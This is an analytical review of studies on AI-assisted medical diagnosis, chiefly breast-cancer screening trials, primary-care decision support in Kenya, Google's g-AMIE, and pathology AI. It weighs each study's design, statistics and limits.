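The AI was less accurate than the radiologists overall, but it improved the result because it was more accurate than they were on the cases where it was confident. It cleared 63% of the examinations. The thresholds can be set to favour different aims. One setting would have let the AI clear 74% of examinations with sensitivity about the same as a radiologist's. Another would have let it clear 45% and raised sensitivity to 93.3%, but lowered specificity to 91.0%.

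The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every prefilled report and every warning. Leibig and colleagues, whose study the AI's maker funded, argue that radiologists who corrected the AI's mistakes could only improve on these results. But radiologists also reject correct flags, as they did in the NHS study, and each rejection would reduce the benefit. The data also included only cancers that the two-reader programme had found, so the safety net mostly caught what a second radiologist would have caught anyway. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* later examined AI in routine German screening.

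RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch system that Sarah Verboom and her colleagues tested on old mammograms from Utrecht. The AI estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, its own uncertainty, because such systems are often overconfident. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone clears or recalls the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual.

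The AI decided 38% of the examinations by itself. Per thousand women, the system would have recalled 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for ordinary double reading. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty estimate identified the cases where it was less reliable.

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain. Referring those examinations to radiologists therefore gives them cases that they find harder too. This can still be the best division of labour, but it helps less than it would if radiologists found those cases easy.

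A referral system also has nobody to catch the AI's mistakes when it is confident. In the Dutch data, the AI confidently cleared a 52-year-old woman with an early, non-invasive cancer. The original programme had found the cancer only because the second radiologist disagreed with the first and the second's view prevailed in arbitration. The AI would also have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist looking at the images. Verboom suggests that women may find the system more acceptable if radiologists review those recalls, but the radiologists could then overrule correct ones.

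*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework, presented at a radiology conference in late 2026, that leaves every decision with the radiologist. The framework indicates whether the AI's positive or negative prediction is reliable, or whether she should rely on her own assessment. Readers detected 95% of cancers with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided. A third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Overall AUC did not differ significantly, and some of the extra detections may have come from readers flagging more women. The researchers say larger studies are needed.

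### Alerts in the background

In primary care, an AI has no single yes-or-no question to answer, and a clinician who had to read its advice on every decision would soon stop reading it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a system used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription.

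A green tick means that the AI has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to follow its advice. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The advice was to check his heart because his heart rate was high. The clinical officer heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert worked well because she could test it herself within a minute.

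Penda had to experiment with the timing. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The developers then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They also had to make the AI less strict about missing details in the patient's history, because clinicians began to ignore alerts when they got too many.

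Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians who had the system with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the system, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid the errors that trigger these alerts. But the reviewers saw only the records, and the system also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

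A later randomised trial measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult. The trial rules out a large benefit to patients in the first two weeks, but a small benefit remains possible.

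Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered only 284 of these responses justified. Since only 82 alerts lacked a favourable rating, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses followed advice the experts had rated as safe and appropriate. Presumably the clinicians had often acted on only part of it. Clinicians may therefore under-rely on advice even when a compulsory alert ensures that they see it.

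### A physician who approves the AI's plan

In the most ambitious of these procedures, the AI interviews the patient first. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that does this by text. During the interview, g-AMIE may not give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice, and a separate AI component checks each reply for either. Afterward, it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician must approve the message before the patient receives it.

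The physician could edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She could also read the full conversation to check whether the note matched it. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely than it should have. But the physician could not examine the patient or ask a quick question, and if g-AMIE had not asked about a symptom, she had no answer to check.

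Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to the AI system g-AMIE, to a physician with only a few years' experience, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them was allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them.

| Who interviewed the patient | Correct diagnosis listed first | Scenarios where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
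|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Physician | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

The reviewers' edits improved about four of g-AMIE's 60 diagnoses and made 13 (21.7%) worse. The same kind of review was more useful for the human interviewers, whose diagnoses needed more correction. Independent raters judged the reviewers' decisions appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In the other half, they mostly thought the notes needed different edits.

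Some of this apparent harm may come from the scoring. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnosis, and raters may have marked the notes down for that. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and added tests or more urgent care where they thought the plan needed them. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates the human interviewers, who had no training in withholding advice. Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study, though the reviewers found it demanding.

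### Who should give way?

None of these procedures covers what the expert should do if she still disagrees after looking at the AI's answer. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) review philosophers' proposals. They begin with a CT scan that a physician considers normal and an AI system flags as abnormal.

One proposal is that the physician should defer to the AI. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a mild version to Grote and Berens (2020), who imagined a dermatologist and an AI disagreeing about a skin lesion with similar confidence. They wrote that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" because the AI has probably learned from several experts. Their argument does not require the AI to be more accurate than the dermatologist. Bjerring and Busch (2021) make the stronger claim that a physician should align her verdict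 with that of an AI that outperforms her, although they worry that this would make care less centred on the patient.

If the physician defers to the AI on the CT scan, she will treat the scan as abnormal and catch abnormalities she had missed. But an AI that is more accurate than she is overall can still be wrong about most of the scans it flags, as the NHS mammography system was. Deferring is therefore easier to justify when it leads to another test than when it leads straight to a risky treatment.

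Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement" under which another physician must give an opinion if the AI contradicts the first physician's initial diagnosis. They argue that two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility, which neither can do with an AI. On the CT scan, a colleague may well notice a visible abnormality that the first physician overlooked. If people cannot see the abnormality, the colleague will probably also call the scan normal, and both physicians will be more confident in the wrong answer. The NHS arbitration panels had this problem with many of the cancers that were discovered later.

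Pozzi and colleagues object that getting a second opinion when a physician and an AI disagree takes time and may only add a third view. The rule also directs attention away from cases where the two agree, even though both can be wrong. They also criticize guidelines that let humans overrule an AI but don't explain when they should.

One proposal is to find out why the physician and the AI disagree. For example, an AI might recommend a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient. She may know that the patient fears another bleed, or she may weigh the same risks differently. After considering the AI's recommendation, she might settle on a shorter course of treatment. If they disagree about an abnormality on a CT scan, she could check whether an old scar explains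 it, repeat the scan or order a different test.

This approach suits treatment decisions better than screening. A radiologist who spends 20 seconds on a mammogram can't investigate every disagreement, and the AI's box and score give her little to investigate. She also has to either recall the woman or clear her, with no compromise like a shorter course of treatment. Pozzi and colleagues deliberately offer no default rule, so a physician who can't find an explanation for the disagreement still doesn't know whether to trust the AI's judgment or her own. If the AI has a better record than she does on that kind of case, she has good reason to act on its flag, at least by ordering a test that doesn't depend on either reading.

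### The cost of independent opinions

An expert and an AI disagree more often when they judge a case separately than when the expert sees the AI's answer first. If she always adopted the AI's answer, there would be no disagreements to settle, but nobody would correct the AI's mistakes in cases she would have judged correctly on her own. Separate judgments make those corrections possible, but if the AI is more accurate than the expert, someone has to distinguish the cases in which only she is right from a larger number in which only the AI is right.

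Settling disagreements between independent opinions takes work, and the person who does it may discard the information those opinions provided. When AI replaced the second reader, the NHS panels had many more cases to settle, and they rejected nearly all the additional cancers that had been flagged. Referral systems avoid many disagreements by letting the AI alone decide the cases it is confident about, but those cases then lack a second opinion that might catch the AI's mistakes.

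## What has AI reading shown in routine radiology?

Researchers tested many of the procedures described so far on stored images or written cases, so the results didn't affect anyone's care. Several breast screening programmes have since used AI in routine work. Their records show which women the radiologists recalled, which of those women had cancer and, in one trial, which cancers were found later. That trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran in southwest Sweden, and its leader, Kristina Lång, calls it the largest study so far of AI in any kind of cancer screening (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

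### One reader instead of two

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, as usual. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist still read every examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to finish reading the images before switching on the AI's marks.

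The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on examinations they know are low-risk and miss fewer cancers on those they know are high-risk. The researchers also told them to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously harmless, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women.

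| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

The AI group had 44% fewer readings, 29% more detected cancers and only seven more false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and 53 were invasive. Most of these 53 were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. But 33 of the 53 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly.

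The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, because they rolled a die before each session to choose the group.

#### What "non-inferior" means here

The trial's main result was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

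The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI procedure non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the interval was just inside that margin, at 18%. In a group of this size, an 18% increase would mean about 17 more women with an interval cancer. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. A programme would still have to judge whether 44% less reading justifies that risk.

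The result also doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. If there were no real difference between the procedures, a gap of 11 or more cancers would arise by chance in about four trials out of ten. ecancer nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as a finding, and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls it clinically relevant. An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the reduction was not statistically significant.

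Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this figure also needs care. Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355, although randomly assigned groups of equal size should have had about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest must be tumours the AI procedure found that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years or never have troubled the woman. Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes, though finding the first kind early may save her life and finding the second only exposes her to unnecessary treatment. If AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screens.

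#### The same idea in Copenhagen

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, adopted a similar procedure in November 2021 without a trial. One radiologist reads the examinations that Transpara scores as low-risk, about two thirds of the total, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared the women screened in the following 11 months with those screened in the year before. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand women, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did a third less reading.

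The typical gap since a woman's last screen also grew over the same period, from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumours almost five more months to develop. Vejborg, who heads the programme, partly accounts for this in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026) by comparing women with similar gaps. Among those last screened between 2.33 and 2.66 years earlier, detection was 6.4 per thousand before AI and 9.6 with it. However, the fall in recalls may have been mostly a return to normal. In her figures, the recall rate was 2.5% in the previous screening round, so the rate in the year before AI was unusually high.

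The radiologists recalled 215 of 53,438 women whom the AI had scored as low-risk, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. According to Vejborg, all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the last examination. The radiologists had the earlier images, but the AI did not. RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) shows the mammogram of a 62-year-old woman whom the AI gave a score of 2. Her radiologist saw a lesion that was absent from her previous screen, and tests found a 25 mm invasive tumour.

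#### AI in the second reader's place

In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, the two radiologists and the AI read the same mammograms independently, so the researchers could also work out what each combination of readers would have found. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The recall rate would have been 4% lower with one radiologist plus AI.

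Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) add in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that AI alone was also non-inferior, with a ratio of 0.98. The AI worked alone only at the first reading, and radiologists still decided at the consensus discussion whom to recall. Without that discussion, false alarms are a serious problem. In a Danish simulation that Vejborg describes, an AI set to match the radiologists' sensitivity would have recalled 5,825 women without cancer out of 114,421, compared with 2,107 under double reading.

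### A second look at women whom both readers had cleared

An AI can also be added to two readers instead of replacing one. The GEMINI study did this in the Scottish region of Grampian, where radiologists and other trained readers read breast screening mammograms for the NHS. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, followed 10,889 women. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with arbitration where needed, and nobody saw the AI's result until they had finished. If they had cleared a woman but the AI flagged her for recall, readers looked at her images again.

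This happened for 1,345 women, and the readers recalled 55 of them. Eleven of the 55 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that ordinary reading had found. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and none of those seven was of the lowest grade. Readers had already discussed and cleared four of the 11 women at the first arbitration.

Nearly two thirds of the extra reviews took under 30 seconds. When readers decided against a recall, their most common reason was that the area had not changed since the last mammogram (54%), followed by a harmless appearance (30%). They recorded "no lesions seen" in only 2.4% of cases, so they were usually dismissing something visible. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women they cleared had cancer, though the three-year follow-up should show this. In the NHS arbitration study, panels rejected about three quarters of the AI's correct flags on cancers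 that were found later, so these readers were probably wrong to clear some of the women too.

GEMINI's often-quoted reduction in workload comes from a simulation. In it, the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. Readings fell by 31% if one person settled each of the AI's extra flags, or by 19% if three did. These figures exclude the time spent on follow-up tests. Vejborg estimates that one woman's tests take a radiologist as long as 30 to 50 single readings. By that estimate, the 55 recalls took more time than all 1,345 reviews.

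The AI also could not assess many of the women who came for screening. It rejected as unsuitable about a tenth of the mammograms it received, and an error in an old computer system kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it.

A screening unit in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, tried a similar approach, using Transpara as an independent third reader. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report 115 cancers among 15,356 women. The AI flagged ten cancers that no radiologist did and missed 13 that a radiologist flagged.

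To find those ten cancers, the radiologists discussed 861 more cases and recalled 149 more women, or about one cancer for every 15 extra recalls. In GEMINI, it was one for every five extra recalls. The German radiologists recalled about 17% of the women flagged only by the AI and the Scottish readers recalled 4%, but both groups found cancer in about 1% of the women flagged this way. The thresholds and populations differed, but recalling four times the share of women doesn't seem to have uncovered many more cancers.

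The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a slow-growing type. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that some common drugs do not work against. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that programmes still need human readers. In MASAI, however, screening found 16 triple-negative cancers in the AI group and six in the control group. Neither study had enough of these cancers to show whether AI is worse at finding them.

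### Clearing most examinations and warning about a few

The largest study of AI in daily screening is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It put into practice the referral system that Leibig and colleagues had simulated, except that radiologists still read the examinations that the AI cleared. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. For about 1.5%, it had a safety-net warning ready in case a radiologist judged the images normal. Two radiologists were responsible for each woman, and each chose whether to use the software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

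#### From 2,233 warnings to 204 cancers

The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the warning in 1,077 of them (48%) and changed their assessment. Those cases went to a consensus conference, which recalled 541 women. Of these, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with about 14% of all women recalled in the AI group.

PRAIM reports that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of the women even without a warning. A somewhat lower number would still be a large contribution, since the AI group had 1,679 cancers in total.

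Radiologists accepted these warnings far more readily than the Scottish readers accepted the extra flags in GEMINI. They had good reason to, because at least 9% of the women with a warning had cancer, while the GEMINI readers found cancer in under 1% of the women flagged. The German software showed a warning only when its score was very high. Still, radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and until the follow-up is complete it will be unclear how many of those women had cancer.

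#### What radiologists found in examinations tagged normal

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists using it read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor a warning. They and their colleagues recalled 1,905 of the women whose examinations were tagged as normal, and 20 of those recalled had cancer.

The researchers then simulated leaving all the normal-tagged examinations unread. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists found about one in 84 of the detected cancers by reading these examinations, and the readings led to 1,885 needless recalls, almost a fifth of the total. The readings took 39 seconds on average, which is above the median because a few took much longer. At that pace,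 reading each of these examinations once takes about 84 hours per cancer found, and German screening requires two readings.

These figures describe a quick look by someone who often knew that the AI had found nothing, and a more independent look might find more. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 such cancers instead of 20. The tag could have made them less watchful, but they recalled slightly more of the women with this tag than the control group did, so they were not simply accepting it. The difference may instead be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which cases to read with the AI. Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found many more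 than that.

#### How radiologists' choices distorted the comparison

Radiologists could see the normal tags in their list of cases before choosing which software to use. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program could enlarge all four images together and made it easier to share annotations at a consensus conference. This switching put too many of the suspicious examinations in the control group.

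The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per thousand women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
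| Cancers, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More than half of the difference in detection comes from the adjustment, which also reverses the result for recalls. The adjustment goes in the right direction, because the control group had more than its share of suspicious cases, but it may not be exact. Among the examinations without a normal tag, the AI rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may still have had slightly more cancers to find. The researchers also tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%, but with a range from −9.9% to 11.6%.

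The 204 cancers found through the safety net come to 0.8 per thousand women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. This count doesn't depend on the control group, so it is good separate evidence that the AI raised detection.

### Where a radiologist's look finds the most cancer

In all these programmes, radiologists had to look at some examinations only because of the AI's report, or in spite of it. How many cancers they found depended greatly on which examinations those were.

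| Examinations that radiologists looked at | Number | Women recalled | Cancers | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: AI tagged them normal | 154,891 | 1,905 | 20 | 7,745 |
| Copenhagen: AI scored them low-risk | 53,438 | 215 | 14 | 3,817 |
| GEMINI: AI flagged them after both readers had finished | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| Gelsenkirchen: only the AI flagged them | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |
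| PRAIM: the safety net warned a radiologist who had seen nothing | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 |

A programme short of radiologists would find more cancers if they spent less time on the examinations the AI clears and more on those it flags. The Copenhagen figures also suggest that checking cleared examinations is most useful when the AI has no earlier images for comparison. Radiologists in Copenhagen found twice as many cancers per examination as those in PRAIM, and all the cancers they found involved a change that the AI could not detect without earlier images. PRAIM's software processes earlier images when it has them, so its radiologists had less to add. The two programmes differ in other ways, including where they set the threshold.

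Radiologists who still read the cleared examinations might also notice within weeks if a fault or a change of equipment made the AI miss more tumours, a benefit the table does not capture. A programme that had stopped reading these examinations would have to wait for interval cancers to appear or rely on other monitoring.

### How far the results agree

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the studies published up to the end of 2025. In the three trials with random assignment or several readings of the same women, AI procedures found 13% more cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 17% fewer to 55% more. In five other studies, including PRAIM and the Danish study, they found 22% more, with a much narrower interval of 8% to 37%. Ciurescu and colleagues are suspicious of the second result, because weaker designs would be expected to show better results if something other than the AI had changed.

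This warning is generally sound but less convincing for these numbers. MASAI, the only randomised trial among them, found a 29% increase, more than the average of the weaker studies. The average for the stronger group is lower because it also includes ScreenTrustCAD, where AI replaced one reader, and a Korean study where AI assisted a single reader and raised detection by 14%. Ciurescu and colleagues advise against using that average because AI did different jobs in the trials.

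A small Israeli study shows how an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection at one hospital rose from 6.2 cancers per thousand in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, after the hospital introduced AI. But about half of the mammograms were diagnostic examinations rather than routine screens. Among women aged 50 to 74, the group that Israel invites for screening, detection fell from 3.2 to 1.8 per thousand. The 2021 figure for this group rests on only nine cancers. The hospital also did not record whether its radiologists had consulted the AI in any given case, so neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of the AI's effect.

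The programmes' results differ most on recalls, which fell in Copenhagen, rose in a Spanish programme and changed little in MASAI. Ciurescu and colleagues think this depends more on the threshold and on how a programme settles disagreements than on the software. A threshold that works in one place can fail badly in another. At one British site, the manufacturer's setting would have recalled 48% of women, and Kelly and colleagues also needed to adjust their threshold when they ran Google's system live.

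Software updates also make the results harder to apply. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and Copenhagen has since moved to version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. The update therefore helped the AI flag more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but not more of those they miss.

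Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported reading. They have not waited for a second randomised trial. Large trials in Norway (150,000 women planned) and the United States (400,000 planned) have not yet published results.

### Chest X-rays and head scans

These results don't carry over directly to chest X-rays or CT scans of the head. Usually only one radiologist reads such a scan, so if an AI replaced that reading, no human would look at it. The patients are mostly ill or injured, and their scans can show many different conditions. Software that detects only bleeding in the brain cannot clear a head scan, because the patient may have a tumour or a fracture instead.

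It is also harder in routine radiology than in screening to find out afterwards whether the radiologist or the software was right. Screening programmes invite the same women back every two or three years and can look up their cancers in a registry, but a hospital that scans an injured patient once may never learn what its radiologist and its software both missed.

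## What has AI reading shown in pathology?

A pathologist can often learn within a day whether the AI was right, because she has a piece of the patient's tissue and can test it again. Laboratory staff set the tissue in wax, cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that make the cells and their nuclei visible. In a digital laboratory, a scanner turns each stained slice into an image that the pathologist can search and magnify on a screen.

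If the AI outlines a cluster of cells, a pathologist can judge the cells by their shape and arrangement. If she is still unsure, she can order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour cells containing a particular protein. In a lymph node, for example, it turns stray breast cancer cells brown. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram, by contrast, has to call the woman back to learn more.

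Staining cannot settle every disagreement. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, from the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, reports that stains provide a reference standard for finding a tumour, but that laboratories have none in place for grading it or estimating a percentage of cells.

### Two trials in Utrecht

The CONFIDENT-B trial tested AI on sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that a breast tumour drains into. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports on 190 specimens examined by a hospital's breast pathologists, who worked with AI for two weeks, then without it for two weeks, in alternation. Visiopharm's software outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, with red for the highest probability. Whenever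 a pathologist found no cancer, the laboratory stained a neighbouring slice, as Dutch guidelines require.

The table shows how many of the cancer deposits each found on the ordinary slides, before staining. The researchers calculated the last column afterwards from the AI's outlines on all the specimens with cancer.

| Size of deposit | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
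| 2 mm or more | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |
| Under 2 mm (micrometastasis) | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |

With AI, pathologists needed the stain to find 40% of the cases, compared with 44% without AI. The AI group happened to have more tiny deposits, and after adjusting for deposit size, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the need for the stain by 32% (confidence interval 12% to 65%). They estimated the saving at about €3,000, not counting the price of the software. The hospital still spent about €33,000 on stains during the trial, mostly on nodes without cancer.

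With AI, the pathologists overlooked two micrometastases that the stain revealed. One lay in tissue that heat had damaged during surgery, and the AI missed it too. The AI had outlined part of the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist apparently never checked those marks. The software drew about ten outlines per slide, or more than 90 per specimen, and most were yellow and harmless. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* reports a similar burden from another team's test of a certified algorithm, with a median of 128 marks per case.

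van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose to stop staining apparently clear nodes unless the patient had drug treatment before surgery, since only then do isolated tumour cells affect her care. They argue that the AI missed no micrometastasis that was visible on the slide. But a patient's treatment depends on what the pathologist reports, and pathologists with AI missed two of ten. They might have searched harder without a stain to fall back on, but the trial did not test that. It also could not detect false alarms that pathologists had accepted, because nobody stained a node after a pathologist had reported cancer in it.

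CONFIDENT-P tested AI on prostate biopsies from 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) found in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that stain use per patient with cancer was 45% lower with AI, which saved €1,700. Some of this saving may not be due to AI, because pathologists in the comparison group used stained slides routinely, while those with AI looked at the ordinary slides first and ordered stains as needed. A laboratory could switch to ordering stains as needed without buying software. AI did not reduce reading time. Pathologists reported high confidence in 80% of their diagnoses with AI and 56% without it.

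### Paige Prostate from authorisation to routine use

The software in CONFIDENT-P is part of Paige Prostate. In September 2021, this became the first AI pathology product that the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, authorised through its route for new types of device, according to CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021). The FDA relied on a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without the software. The software improved detection of cancer on single slides by 7.3% on average and did not affect the reading of benign slides. The study did not evaluate the final diagnosis, which usually depends on several biopsies from the same man.

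Three English hospitals have since tested that in practice. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), specialists in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol used Paige Prostate for 1,049 cases. For 386 of these, at two of the hospitals, the pathologist had to lock in a report before seeing the AI's output. If the pathologist and the AI disagreed on whether there was cancer, or differed enough on its grade, the pathologist ordered a stain or asked a colleague, who could see both opinions.

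This happened in 142 cases, and pathologists chose to have another 16 checked. The final report changed in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%), and in five of them the change could have affected treatment. Two of the changes were to the diagnosis and 19 were to the Grade Group, a five-step scale of how aggressive the cancer looks.

The published list of these changes suggests that the AI was often useful even when its grade was wrong. The final grade matched the AI's in nine of the 19 cases. In the other ten, it matched neither the AI's grade nor the pathologist's first one. In two of those, the AI had proposed a higher grade and the final report gave a lower one. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from having a colleague look again, whatever the reason for asking. Browning and colleagues did not send a random sample of cases for a second opinion, so their study can't show how much of the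 benefit came from this.

Even a locked report can differ from what a pathologist would have done without AI. In one case, the pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain, but reported it as benign because she knew the AI's opinion was coming. The AI flagged the spot, and further checks led to a diagnosis of cancer. This was recorded as a cancer that she missed and the AI found, though she might have ordered the stain herself without the AI.

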